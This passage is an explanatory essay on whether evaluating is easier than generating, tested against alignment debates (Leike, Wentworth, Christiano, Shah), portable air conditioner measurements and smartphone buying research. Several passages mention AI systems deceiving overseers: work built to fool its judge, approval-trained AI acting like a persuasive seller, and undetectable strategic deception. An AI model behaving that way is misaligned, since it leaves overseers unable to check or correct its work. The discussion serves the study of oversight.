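# Does consumer product choice show that evaluating is easier than generating?

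## The argument from smartphones and what it would have to show

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Much of it depends on oversight, which is how people check and correct what an AI system does. One form of oversight, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shapes much of how chatbots behave. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. The method can only be as good as the ratings, and it becomes less clear who could supply good ones as AI systems take on work that few people could do themselves, such as writing very long programs or doing original research.

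A common claim is that evaluation is easier than generation. Generation means producing a thing, such as a phone, a program or a research result, and evaluation means judging how good it is, alone or against alternatives. Verification is evaluation against a definite criterion that a thing either meets or fails, though people debating the claim often use "verification" and "evaluation" interchangeably. If the claim is true, people could supervise machines that work better than they do. Its supporters find evidence in mathematics, sport, hiring and shopping. Shopping is unusually easy to test because economists, laboratories and regulators have spent decades measuring how well people choose products.

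### Leike's argument

In a December 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, used consumer products to argue that evaluating is easier than generating. He found it "so much easier to compare the quality of different smartphones" than to build a better one. He thought this was true both of specifications, such as memory or pixel count, and of fuzzier qualities, such as how pleasant a phone is to hold and how long its battery lasts. He said the same of most products, especially technology, and gave this as the reason people pay attention to reviews on Amazon and YouTube.

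He also said the argument fails when individual buyers cannot easily judge a product and governments regulate it lightly. Low-quality goods then often flood the market. His example was nutritional supplements, which a buyer cannot check without laboratory equipment. This exception fits his argument, because if buyers' judgment keeps phones good, quality should drop when buyers cannot judge. But it also leaves room for other explanations of good products. Decent phones might result from discerning buyers, strict rules, or a few competent reviewers whom everybody else follows.

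Leike's examples go beyond products. He points out that spectators can tell who is ahead at chess or soccer without being able to play well, and that employers judge staff in far less time than the staff spend working. His most quantitative example comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, and reviewing one takes about 12 hours in total, yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This figure makes the reviewers look somewhat better than they are, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on more than 60% of papers. Two committees can also agree because they share a taste for the wrong papers. Leike grants that the principle has exceptions outside shopping (writing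 your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is yours) and that none of his examples proves it true of alignment research.

The claim matters to Leike because the research plan he favors depends on it. He wants people to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to make faster progress on alignment than they can, because he does not expect them to find a complete solution by themselves. Such systems would generate most of the research. People would judge it with help from AI assistants, discard whatever they could not rigorously evaluate, and use their judgments to train systems for harder tasks. If judging research took as much effort and skill as producing it, people would gain little from this arrangement. Leike adds that purely human research would also be in trouble in that case, because whoever found a solution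 could not convince anyone else that it worked.

### Wentworth's household goods

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post of June 2024, he considers the things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways that he had not noticed when buying it, that plainly made his life worse, and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He thinks this is normal for most goods, and cites an earlier dispute about portable air conditioners as a detailed example. He suggests that manufacturers have no reason to spend money on removing flaws that buyers do not notice, because those flaws do not affect what people buy.

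Wentworth gave the best illustration later, in the comments. He had often sat at a desk until his neck hurt. It took him some investigation to work out that the chair, desk and screen were holding his head at an awkward angle, because he had been adjusting to it without noticing. He thinks most ergonomic faults are like this. He also suspects that engineers often know they are making compromises an informed customer would refuse, and says that most of the software engineers he knows at large technology companies will readily explain what is wrong with their own products. So in his account, the buyer usually can't evaluate the product, but someone else can.

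It is unclear how often this happens. Wentworth does not say how many of his possessions failed. He agrees that his view is testable, but says that testing it would take a lot of work, since it requires deep research into many different objects. One commenter had the opposite experience, and found that reading up on popular products mostly revealed clever features he had not appreciated. He also asked what "bad" meant. Anyone with unlimited effort could find an improvement to any object, but a buyer has an evening at most, and may reasonably be content with a purchase that improves life for that much effort. Another commenter thought that Wentworth found flaws because he was cleverer than many of the engineers, and that most people could research the same objects and notice nothing. Wentworth partly agreed, but replied that a typical engineer would still see the problems within their own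 specialty. If most buyers would miss the flaws even after looking hard, though, evaluation is harder than he says.

Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI. They will get back work with important flaws that are hard to see, because they do not fully understand what they want or know where to look. He thinks there is a real chance that delegating most of the work will succeed, but he does not expect that to be the usual outcome.

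### "Easier" and "easy"

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth's post argues against the claim that verification is *easy*, when the claim in dispute is that it is *easier than generation*. Shah said he did not much care whether his refrigerator or keyboard had faults he had failed to spot, unless Wentworth also believed that making a better one from scratch would take less effort than spotting them. Another commenter made the same point by saying he could tell that a chair was comfortable, that a water bottle did not leak and that a pepper grinder ground pepper, but could not make any of them.

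The distinction is sound. Suppose a job takes 10,000 hours to do and 1,000 hours to check properly. Checking is ten times easier, but a supervisor who has only an afternoon still cannot do it. Knowing that checking is easier is enough for someone deciding whether to buy a refrigerator or build one, but someone who wants to know whether the refrigerator is any good needs to know how much an afternoon of checking would reveal.

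Wentworth answered the chair example by saying that every object has some easily checked properties, which buyers can safely leave to the manufacturer, but that these rarely include everything the buyer cares about. His complaint also applies to flaws shared by every product on sale, which the smartphone example leaves out. Leike's buyer ranks the available phones against each other, but if every desk chair in a shop strains the neck, a buyer who ranks them perfectly will still end up with a bad chair.

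How much an overlooked flaw matters depends on the job. Mark Xu, who had worked at the Alignment Research Center, accused Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to verify while relying on the much bolder claim that most important properties are. Wentworth replied that for AI he needed only the modest claim. He argued that if people's survival depends on a system having a property that nobody can verify, they cannot safely delegate the work of aligning it, however many other properties they can check. He gave strategic deception as a possible example. Xu responded that deception covers many behaviours, that people can detect some of them, and that each one they detect is evidence about how dangerous the system is. The stakes are usually much lower with a chair, since someone who buys a poor one loses some money and comfort and can buy another.

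In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Shah himself compares delegating alignment research to hiring. He would like to hire people more competent than he is, but one risk is hiring someone whose work looks good only because Shah is bad at evaluating it. He thinks this risk is worse with AI and has to be managed, so he does not treat evaluation as easy.

### Christiano's position

Wentworth wrote that Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and founded the Alignment Research Center, believes that verifying solutions is generally easy and that delegation therefore works in some deep sense. Wentworth called this his best guess and said he was not trying to state the view as Christiano would. Xu rejected this description outright, writing that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy and takes care over hiring precisely because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at a job.

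Christiano's 2022 comments support Xu. In one exchange with Wentworth, he said that people's ability to evaluate claims about alignment "absolutely determines whether delegating alignment to machines is easier than doing alignment ourselves". On this view, the open question is how well people can evaluate those claims. In another exchange, he traced the general intuition that evaluating is easier than generating to everyday experience: reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it, and he can tell that software is useful to him more easily than he can write it. He added that there are "plenty of examples where verification is not easier than generation". These remarks may not reflect his later views, because he withdrew from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government, as a commenter in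 the 2024 thread noted.

Leike, Shah and Christiano all claim that evaluating is easier than generating, but none of them claims that a person can judge anything at a glance. Wentworth's strongest evidence is about how well people judge, while theirs is about how much effort judging takes.

### Why P versus NP does not settle it

Theoretical computer science has a precise version of the question, and Leike puts it first in his list. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes answer has evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. One NP problem is whether a logical formula with *n* variables, each either true or false, can be made true by some combination of values. Checking one combination takes a single pass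 through the formula. The obvious way to find one that works is to try all 2ⁿ combinations, which for 50 variables is more than a quadrillion. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can solve every such formula within the limit, even though a proposed solution can always be checked within it.

In a 2022 essay, Wentworth argued that verification is not easier than generation in general. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore implies only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy. He called this "rather a less impressive claim", in a passage that a reader quoted in the 2024 thread. The conjecture leaves open how many real problems have solutions that are easy to verify.

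Wentworth's example of a problem that isn't in NP is choosing a refrigerator. To bring the choice into NP, he says, he would have to write down a logical circuit that some input could satisfy if and only if a given refrigerator was the best one for him by his own long-term values, and he has no idea how to do that. A perfect physical simulation of himself would not help, because neither what he says he wants nor what he chooses is the same as what he values in the long run. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that this was the best refrigerator, he could not check it either, because he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were true.

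A commenter accepted the conclusion but objected to the reasoning, because "problem" in complexity theory means a formally stated computational task. Some of these problems do appear to lie outside NP, such as counting how many combinations satisfy a formula, but even then it is easy to describe a slow procedure that would get the answer. For choosing a refrigerator, there is no procedure to describe, fast or slow. If a function *f* could take any refrigerator and quickly return a number for how good it was for the buyer, the task would be trivial, because the buyer could compute *f* for each model in the shop and take the highest. All the difficulty lies in writing *f*, and complexity theory doesn't help with that because it measures how much computation an already defined task needs. The objection seems right, and it counts against Leike's use of P versus NP as much as Wentworth's.

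The 2022 essay had a second argument, which comes closer to what happens in shops. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. Christiano replied that this compares making a clear case with judging a borderline one. He could satisfy a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making one twelve inches tall, but to check a pile of 6.0000001 inches he would need very fine instruments, or he could just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, he would send back a program he could not follow. Wentworth answered that this works only while the judge knows that the case is doubtful, and someone trying to deceive the judge will look for doubtful cases that seem clear.

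Christiano responded that the judge can have help. Finding a security hole in a program is very hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually quick. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick soon after someone pointed it out. But another participant noted that confirming every flaw a helper reports does not establish that none remain. Similarly, a product reviewer can prove that a phone bends by bending it on camera, but viewers have to take the reviewer's word that a phone is sound.

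Another example from that discussion shows that "verification" can mean checking something on its own or checking it with evidence from its maker. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but deciding whether a given number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard with any known method. The person multiplying chooses the numbers, while the person checking has to deal with whatever arrives, and manufacturers and buyers are in much the same positions. If the maker also supplies the two primes, checking becomes easy, because the checker can test that each is prime and multiply them. Whether sellers supply evidence that good, and whether buyers can understand it, are questions about markets.

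### Four claims in one example

The smartphone example is persuasive partly because it makes four claims at once.

One claim the argument needs is that evaluation takes less work than generation. For phones this is almost certainly true, since development takes large teams of engineers and a comparison takes an evening. For AI it depends on whether evaluation is compared with the AI's work or with the work a person would have to do instead. In his newsletter, Jack Clark summarises an economics paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which models the arrival of very capable AI as a meeting of two cost curves: the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while human biology limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. If an AI system writes a program in a minute and a person needs an hour to review it, evaluation takes longer than generation. The review still saves time for a person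 who would have needed a week to write the program, and Leike's plan relies on that comparison. But the time needed for review would limit how quickly the work could be done.

Another claim is that buyers' evaluations are accurate. Someone who picks a phone by its colour evaluates it with very little effort but may misjudge its quality. Testing buyers' accuracy requires comparing their judgments with an independent measure of quality, such as an instrument reading or an expert test. Their satisfaction is not enough by itself, because few people regularly use the phones they turned down.

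The buyers in Leike's example also have help, although his wording suggests that they judge phones on their own. When they read Amazon and YouTube reviews, they pass part of the work to an intermediary, meaning anyone who evaluates on the buyer's behalf, such as a reviewer, testing laboratory, regulator or retailer. This doesn't in itself undermine Leike's plan, which includes AI assistance for human judges, but it changes what the example is evidence for. A buyer who relies on a reviewer has to judge the reviewer, and someone who is good at choosing phones may not be good at judging reviewers.

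The last claim is that the judgment stays reliable when the seller tries to influence it. Sellers write the advertisements, choose which figures to print on the box and know which reviews shoppers read. Leike accepts that work designed to fool whoever judges it may be much harder to evaluate. An AI system trained to win people's approval is in some ways more like the company selling a phone, which tries to persuade buyers, than like the phone itself.

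One of these claims can be true when another is false. A judgment that takes little effort may be wrong, an accurate one may be entirely a laboratory's work, and a reliable reviewer may become unreliable once manufacturers learn what he measures.

### What a buyer can find out, and when

Economists distinguish the qualities buyers can judge well from those they are likely to misjudge. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated qualities a buyer can check before paying, now called search attributes, from those a buyer can learn only by using the product, now called experience attributes. The style of a dress is a search attribute, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience attribute. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence attributes, which a buyer cannot judge even after use. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers the same way whether or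 not the organ was diseased, so they cannot tell from the result whether the operation was necessary.

The terms apply to attributes, and a single product usually has all three kinds. A phone's screen size is a search attribute. Its battery life and its comfort over a month are experience attributes, though a minute in the shop gives some idea of the comfort. For nearly every owner, whether the phone's software passes personal data to other companies is a credence attribute. How an attribute is classified depends on the buyer's knowledge and equipment. A laboratory can check before purchase things that a customer could not find out in years of use.

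They also change with time, as Darby and Karni recognised, because a quality that becomes apparent only after a long delay is hard to tell from one that never does. Wentworth's sore neck is a borderline case. He had all the experience anyone could need to judge his desk and chair, but for a long while he did not connect the pain with them. Repeat purchases could not have pushed the manufacturer to improve the chair during that time, since he would have bought the same one again.

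## Portable air conditioners and the test of a disputed example

The air conditioner dispute that Wentworth cited in 2024 began in 2022, when he searched Amazon for an air conditioner and sorted the results by average customer rating. The top-rated new one was a portable model, which stands on wheels in the room and connects to a window by a hose. It averaged 4.7 stars out of 5, and only four of its 104 reviews gave it one star. The photograph showed a single hose, so Wentworth concluded that the machine must be pulling hot outdoor air into the house. He could not find a review that mentioned this, even among the one-star ones.

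He used the unit to illustrate his claim that companies leave major flaws in place when buyers miss them or blame them on something else. He thought the same was true of charities, whose donors rarely see the results, and of business software, which in his experience sells by looking good to the managers who choose it. He thought time would not help, because an owner who misses the flaw this summer will probably miss it next summer, and that regulation would only shift the job of noticing it to a regulator. He expected AI developers, likewise, to fix only the faults they could see.

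Several readers, most persistently Christiano, objected that single-hose units work well enough. In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth announced an experiment to settle the matter and admitted that he had cherry-picked the example. Because he had chosen a case he expected to support his wider view, being right about it would be weak evidence for that view, but being wrong would seriously undermine it.

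### How one hose draws in hot air

An air conditioner moves heat from one stream of air to another. In a two-hose portable unit, one hose brings in outdoor air, the machine heats it, and the other hose carries it back out. Room air passes through separate vents, loses heat and returns to the room without mixing with the outdoor air.

A single-hose unit draws all its air from the room. It cools some of that air and blows it back, then heats the rest and sends it out of the window. This loss of air slightly lowers the pressure in the room, so replacement air seeps in through gaps around doors, windows and walls, a process engineers call infiltration. On a hot day most of the replacement air is hot, and it may enter in rooms far from the machine, where nobody would think to connect the heat with the air conditioner. One reader bought a single-hose unit after reading customer reviews at Costco,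 and found that the rest of the home stayed hot however many fans they used to spread the cold air. The reader worked out why only later, while idly thinking about the machine.

The unit still cools the room, because the air it expels is hotter than the air that replaces it. Some readers thought Wentworth was denying this, and he added a correction. His claim was that the design wastes so much of its cooling that buyers who understood the problem would gladly pay for a second hose.

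### Working out the loss on paper

Whether they would pay depends on how much cooling the missing hose costs them, and Christiano proposed a simple formula for it. Each pound of exhaust air carries out heat in proportion to the difference between the exhaust temperature and the indoor temperature. If a pound of outdoor air replaces it, that air brings in heat in proportion to the difference between the outdoor temperature and the indoor temperature. The share of the machine's work that infiltration undoes is therefore:

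loss = (outdoor − indoor) / (exhaust − indoor)

Suppose it is 85°F outdoors and the unit keeps the room at 70°F. Christiano had read in online forums that exhaust air reaches about 130°F, which gives a loss of 15/60, or 25%. He estimated that the loss was probably 25–30%. But the result depends heavily on the exhaust temperature, and Wentworth's machine later turned out to exhaust air at only about 100°F, which gives a loss of 15/30, or 50%.

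A commenter who had worked as an energy-efficiency consultant and studied the same effect in clothes dryers then pointed out that both men had missed the air that leaks into and out of every house all the time. When a machine blows air out of the window, more air comes in through the cracks, but less leaks out through them. If the exhaust flow is small compared with the ordinary leakage, the incoming flow grows by only about half of the exhaust flow, which halves the loss from 50% back to 25%. The correction would be weaker in a small, tightly sealed home.

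Humidity raises the estimated loss further. Some of the water vapour in outdoor air condenses as the air cools, releasing heat that the machine must also remove. For outdoor air at 85°F and 50% relative humidity, the consultant estimated that condensation accounts for about 40% of the heat the machine must remove from it. Sunlight through a window warms a room without adding moisture, so humidity creates more extra work for a unit that draws in more outdoor air. Christiano's rough calculation raised the loss by about half, from 25% to a little under 40%, while the consultant thought 35% more likely. Christiano later summarised the best estimate on paper as 40%, and Wentworth endorsed the summary.

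So Christiano's first estimate was not far off, but largely because his errors cancelled out. A 40% loss means that the single-hose unit delivers 60% of the cooling it otherwise would, so adding a second hose would increase cooling by about two-thirds. This caused some confusion in the debate, because Christiano usually gave the loss and Wentworth the gain.

### The cardboard hose

Wentworth owned a single-hose unit that he had bought for a heat wave in 2019. It had two separate external air intakes, so he could attach a second hose made from cardboard boxes to one of them. He preregistered a plan to run the machine both ways in a closed bedroom of about 250 square feet, on a day of at least 80°F, with the thermostat set low enough that the machine never switched off. Once the room temperature stopped changing, he would average readings from nine places and compare the result with the outdoor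 temperature. He was about 90% confident that the difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his best guess was that it would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%, assuming the machine was cooling from 90°F to 80°F.

*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) opens with Wentworth's admission that his main prediction was wrong. Christiano's was too. The room was cooler than the outdoors by these amounts:

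| Fan speed | One hose | Two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

In a control run with the air conditioner switched off, the room was still 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors, which may explain why the increases were so small. Most of the difference in the table therefore had nothing to do with the number of hoses. Wentworth suspected that cooler neighbouring rooms were keeping the temperature down, or that the room warmed too slowly for the runs to reach a steady state.

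He therefore discarded the measure he had chosen in advance and compared the indoor temperatures directly. The room averaged 68.9°F with the machine off, and with the fan on high it averaged 66.3°F with one hose and 63.8°F with two. By this measure, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, almost exactly the doubling he had predicted. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had picked it after seeing the data.

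One commenter got 5.6°F and 9.1°F from the same experiment by subtracting the control run's 13.1°F from the high-fan row of the table. These figures make the second hose about 60% better, though the same method gives only about 30% on low fan. The commenter's figures differ from Wentworth's because Wentworth ran the control in the evening, when it was 82°F outside. It had been about 85°F at the end of the one-hose run and 86°F at the end of the two-hose run. Wentworth's method is correct only if that difference had no effect on the room, and the commenter's only if the room would have warmed by a full degree for every extra degree outside. Neither can be quite right. Wentworth had also set the length of his runs largely around his meetings. The consultant noted that a building takes about a day to respond to a change in temperature, and recommended running each test for longer than that.

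If the truth lies between the two methods, a second hose improved this machine's cooling on high fan by 60% to 100%. The paper estimate, a gain of about two-thirds, falls within that range. But the walls and furniture may still have been cold from earlier runs, making the control run too cool, in which case Wentworth's doubling is an overestimate. Christiano said the experiment did not meaningfully change his best guess. Wentworth concluded that a measure chosen in advance will probably fail to capture what its author had in mind, especially on the first attempt.

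### What the reviewers felt and measured

An owner has much less evidence than Wentworth did. They can feel the cold air and tell whether the room is comfortable, but they never find out how the room would have felt that afternoon with a second hose. For nearly every owner, the share of cooling lost to infiltration is therefore a credence attribute, even though cooling itself is an experience attribute.

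This makes the 4.7-star rating less damning than it first appears. Reviewers were mostly reporting that the machine cooled the room, which it did. A reader who owned the same model said it cooled a whole apartment by about 10°C during a heat wave of 39–40°C, which made it livable. Christiano argued that buyers misjudge the machine by much less than the full loss of cooling, because they care most about the room it stands in and can feel the temperature there. He guessed that they overrate its benefit by about 10% on average. The design may therefore waste 40% of its cooling while its owners are only slightly wrong about how comfortable it makes them. But Wentworth's complaint still holds, because an owner can judge their comfort perfectly and still not know that another $20 would have bought much more of it.

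The product review site Wirecutter was in a better position to compare the designs because it had tested a model that can run with either one hose or two. Its reviewers found two hoses slightly more effective, but not by enough to matter, and they had usually recommended single-hose units. Wentworth refused to believe this and guessed that the reviewers had tested in cool weather. Christiano showed that at least some of the tests had taken place during a sweltering summer week in Boston, and Wentworth came close to conceding. By his account, he then learned that Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the unit, where the cold air comes out, so the readings would understate any warming in the far corners or the next room. Oliver Habryka, another participant, concluded that the procedure did not seem to account for infiltration at all, although Christiano replied that any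 reading inside the room would reflect part of it.

Wirecutter had also cited owners' reviews as a reason to favour single-hose models, since most owners found them easier to set up. The owners were probably right about that, but part of the expert verdict therefore relied on the impressions of the same buyers who had not noticed the problem. By the time of the debate, Wirecutter's top pick was a dual-hose model with both air channels inside one large hose, though its budget pick still had a single hose.

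### Eighty per cent mild weather

Unlike Wirecutter, the US Department of Energy counts infiltration. It rates portable units by their seasonally adjusted cooling capacity, which combines results for two outdoor temperatures after subtracting the heat that leaks in. The department's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) gives the 95°F result 20% of the weight and the 83°F result 80%. The indoor air is at 80°F in both cases, so most of the rating is based on conditions where the air leaking in is only 3°F warmer than the air it replaces.

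Under Christiano's original formula, with exhaust at 130°F, the loss is 15/50, or 30%, on the 95°F day, but only 3/50, or 6%, on the 83°F day. The weighted average is about 11%. In the ratings Christiano found online, single-hose units scored roughly 15% below similar two-hose ones. Wentworth called the rating "utterly bullshit". Christiano considered the department's method basically reasonable, but too generous to single-hose units, because its weights imply an average of 5.4°F of cooling and he believed people typically wanted about 10°F.

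The record of how the Department of Energy wrote the test gives some support to both of them. De'Longhi, which makes air conditioners, objected that counting infiltration would hurt single-hose models disproportionately and drive them off the market. The department answered that the milder conditions in its revised proposal would reduce the effect. So the manufacturers and the regulator both knew about the flaw, and the resulting rating made it look small. But the law requires the department to measure performance over a representative period of use, and most hours of use are mild. A newer version of the test, which applies only once the department adopts a standard based on it, gives the milder conditions even more weight, at 85.6% to the hotter conditions' 14.4%. These weights come from the department's estimate that a typical unit spends 977 hours a year in the milder conditions and 164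 in the hotter ones. A rating like this is a fair guide to a season's cooling but a poor guide to whether the machine will cope on the hottest afternoon of the year, which is when many people decide to buy one.

Efficiency ratings may also mislead people who compare different kinds of air conditioner. Two energy organisations from the northwestern United States told the department that its tests could make portable units look more efficient than window units, when the opposite is generally true. The department agreed that comparable ratings could help buyers, but kept the tests separate because people use the two products differently.

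Some buyers never see the adjusted figure. Habryka found that most of the top listings on Amazon advertised an older measure of capacity that leaves out infiltration. Christiano looked up two air conditioners there. The one with two hoses was advertised at 14,000 BTU per hour, the usual unit of cooling power, but rated at 9,500 under the federal method. The one with a single hose was advertised at 13,000 and rated at 8,000. The manufacturers' trade association complained to the department that portable air conditioners already had too many metrics.

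### Whether buyers would want the second hose

Wentworth's case also depends on the second hose being cheap. In his results post, he noted that a replacement hose costs about $20 on Amazon, while a unit costs $300–500. He said the improvement would have to be well below 30% before he doubted it was worth buying.

A commenter who had designed consumer products thought this ignored how companies make things. An extra hose may need a larger box, which can cost more to ship, and a single-hose machine with a hose added would still be worse than one designed for two. Another commenter said a two-hose design would need more ducting inside the machine, a window panel with room for two openings, and a second fan, which adds noise. Wentworth replied that the company could ship the hose separately, and that even $40 would be a small price for so large a gain. Shipping the hose separately would avoid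 the larger box, but the machine would still need the second fan and the extra ducting.

The commenter who listed the design problems had also bought a single-hose unit, knowing that two-hose units existed. It was cheaper, so they did not have to save for as long. They expected to move it every day and wanted only one hose to reconnect. They also bought it during hot weather, when having a machine soon mattered more than having the best one. This is only one person, but Wentworth considers it implausible that such buyers exist.

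Surveys suggest that many owners have similar priorities. In evidence submitted to the Department of Energy, 34% of consumers chose a portable unit because they could move it between rooms and 36% because they could store it in cooler weather. Only 22% of owners used one as their main air conditioning, compared with 47% of people with window or wall units. The department doubted that many people move the units between rooms every day, because refitting the hose takes effort, but a second hose would add to that effort.

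Sales patterns are harder to interpret. One commenter checked the largest Dutch online retailer and found that only three of the 694 models labelled as having one or two hoses had two. They thought the market had adapted to a country where people need air conditioning for a few days a year and hardly care about electricity bills. The consultant, who had once pushed for stricter standards for portable units, replied that cooling power matters most on those days. If a second hose added $30 to a $200 machine and 25% to its cooling, buyers would get more cooling for their money from a smaller two-hose unit. Shops would stock mostly single-hose machines whether buyers knowingly preferred them or had never heard of infiltration. The objection that two-hose models were already on sale for anyone who wanted one has the same weakness, because only people who know about the problem have a reason to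 look for them.

### The market in 2026

Several two-hose models on sale in 2026 combine the hoses in one, as Wirecutter's top pick already did in 2022. The model in *Whynter NEX ARC-1030WN Air Conditioner Review* (2026), by the product-testing laboratory RTINGS, draws air in and blows it out through one combined hose, so the owner has only that hose to attach to the window. RTINGS gave it 7.7 out of 10 for cooling large rooms. In RTINGS's *Hisense Tower HIAP0825TWD Air Conditioner Review* (2026), a slimmer two-hose model scored 7.6 for the same task but only 5.4 for size. The home-improvement site Bob Vila also ranks two-hose models first and second among its 2026 picks.

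The British consumer organisation Which? now measures what Wirecutter missed. It judges cooling by how quickly a unit lowers a room's temperature by 10°C and how evenly the cold air spreads. An uneven result could reveal warm air coming in at the far side. However, only members can see which machines did best.

The federal position is less settled. Portable units have had to meet a minimum efficiency standard since January 10, 2025, and the Department of Energy still specifies the test that puts 80% of the weight on mild conditions. But in 2025 the department proposed to stop regulating portable air conditioners. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks* that a product's standards and test procedures stop applying once the department withdraws it from coverage. Consumer and environmental groups responded jointly in the Appliance Standards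 Awareness Project's *Portable ACs Proposed Rollback Comments* (2025). The test was still in the regulations on July 16, 2026, when CustomsMobile, a site that republishes them, last checked for updates. Earlier that month the department had also proposed changing how it sets standards for all appliances, including air conditioners. If it does withdraw coverage, buyers will lose an official rating that gives some weight to infiltration.

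The market has partly corrected the flaw. A buyer in 2026 can get a two-hose machine that is nearly as convenient as a single-hose one, and can find reviewers who recommend it. But single-hose units remain common among cheaper models, and it is unclear how many buyers have switched. In the survey that California's utilities gave the Department of Energy in 2022, only 13% of portable units drew in outdoor air to carry the heat away. The improvement also does not show that buyers learned to recognise the problem. Buyers who have never heard of infiltration may choose the better machines because they cool well, have one hose to attach or get better review scores, in which case competition is reducing the flaw without buyers noticing it. Wentworth's argument largely excludes this possibility, since he assumes that a flaw has to be visible to buyers before a company can profit from removing it.

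### How much work it took

Wentworth could see from a photograph alone that the design had a flaw, but finding out how much it mattered was far harder. Habryka and Wentworth each spent about an hour and a half reading about air conditioner design and ratings, and Christiano said he had spent considerably longer. Wentworth then ran his experiment, after an earlier attempt had gone wrong. All three are unusually comfortable with technical material, yet they still needed a specialist to point out that less air leaks out of a house while the machine runs. In the end, they estimated on paper that a second hose adds about two-thirds to the cooling, while Wentworth interpreted his experiment as showing that it doubles the cooling.

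This is much less work than designing an air conditioner, so it fits Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. It is also much more work than most people would put into a $400 purchase, and few would know which question to start with. Christiano thought he would have found the missing consideration himself in a few hours. Once the consultant explained it, he could see almost at once that it was right. He was less confident about harder subjects, and said that even after hundreds of hours on a question about AI, he would expect to miss points that seemed obvious in retrospect.

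## What smartphone buyers can and cannot check

Phones suit Leike's argument better than air conditioners do. Someone who picks up a phone in a shop learns within minutes how big and heavy it is, how bright the screen looks and whether their thumb can reach the far corner. These are search attributes, and the buyer cannot be wrong about some of them, since a phone that feels too big to the person who will carry it is too big for them. The buyer also needs only a phone that suits them at a price they can afford, not the best one on sale, and choosing the slightly worse of two good phones does little harm.

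But buyers can learn almost nothing in a shop about a phone's battery life, which Leike also listed, or about how well it would survive a fall, how fast it will be in two years or whether its battery is safe.

### How widely buyers look

*Zooming In on Choice* (Bronnenberg, Kim and Mela, 2016) is one of the most detailed records of how people search before buying electronics. It covers 967 people who bought a digital camera online in late 2010. The data came from comScore, a media analytics company. 250,000 computer users had given comScore access to their complete browsing histories (Global Network for Advanced Management, 2016), so the researchers could see what buyers had looked at without relying on the buyers' memories.

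Buyers made 14 searches on average, over about 15 days, but their habits varied widely. Bronnenberg and colleagues report that a quarter of buyers made three searches or fewer and the busiest tenth made 32 or more. At least a quarter looked at only one brand, and a quarter finished within about 35 minutes.

Most people also searched a narrow range. Their early searches strongly predicted the features of the camera they would buy, although they usually came across the actual model only near the end. They seem to have settled early on a kind of camera and then compared models of that kind. This works well for people who already know what they need, but it makes them less likely to discover that a different kind would suit them better. Mela warned, in INFORMS's *Consumers may search online for 30 days*, that the searches might be narrow because reviews are widely available. Buyers who had already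 read a good review could rely on the reviewer's exploration instead of doing their own. Browsing records alone don't show which buyers did this and which never considered an alternative.

Most American phone buyers narrow their choice further by staying with the operating system they already use. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners, a market research firm, has for years put the share at roughly nine in ten. Owners know their old phone well, so their loyalty is some evidence that it served them. But switching means learning a new system and replacing paid apps, so some may stay for convenience.

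The qualities buyers want may also be hard to see in a shop. A 2022 survey by Fraunhofer IZM, a German electronics research institute, found that users care a great deal about how long a device lasts. The institute describes the survey in *New standards for durable electronics*, an article promoting a European label that it helped develop.

### Twenty million votes on sixty photographs

Camera quality should be easier to judge, because anyone can look at two photographs and pick the better one. Marques Brownlee, an American technology reviewer on YouTube, has run a series of blind tests in which his audience votes on pictures of the same scene taken with several phones, without knowing which phone took which picture.

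In 2021 Marques Brownlee (MKBHD) ran his blind smartphone camera test on Instagram as a knockout among 16 phones. iPhone in Canada's *Google Pixel 5a Wins MKBHD’s Annual ‘Blind Smartphone Camera Test’ for 2021* (2021) reports that the winner was the Pixel 5a, which sold for $449. The iPhone 13 Pro beat a Motorola in the first round. No iPhone had won a first-round match in the three previous contests. A knockout is a crude way to rank cameras, though, because a good phone can go out early if it meets a better one.

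The 2022 test moved to a dedicated website, which allowed a more controlled comparison of paired photographs, according to 9to5Google's *Google Pixel 6a and Pixel 7 Pro take top slots*. The test drew more than 21 million votes, and another $449 Google phone, the Pixel 6a, won. Notebookcheck's *Google Pixel 6A crowned as world's best camera smartphone in blind test* reports that critics instead favoured much more expensive phones, such as the Galaxy S22 Ultra and the iPhone 14 Pro Max.

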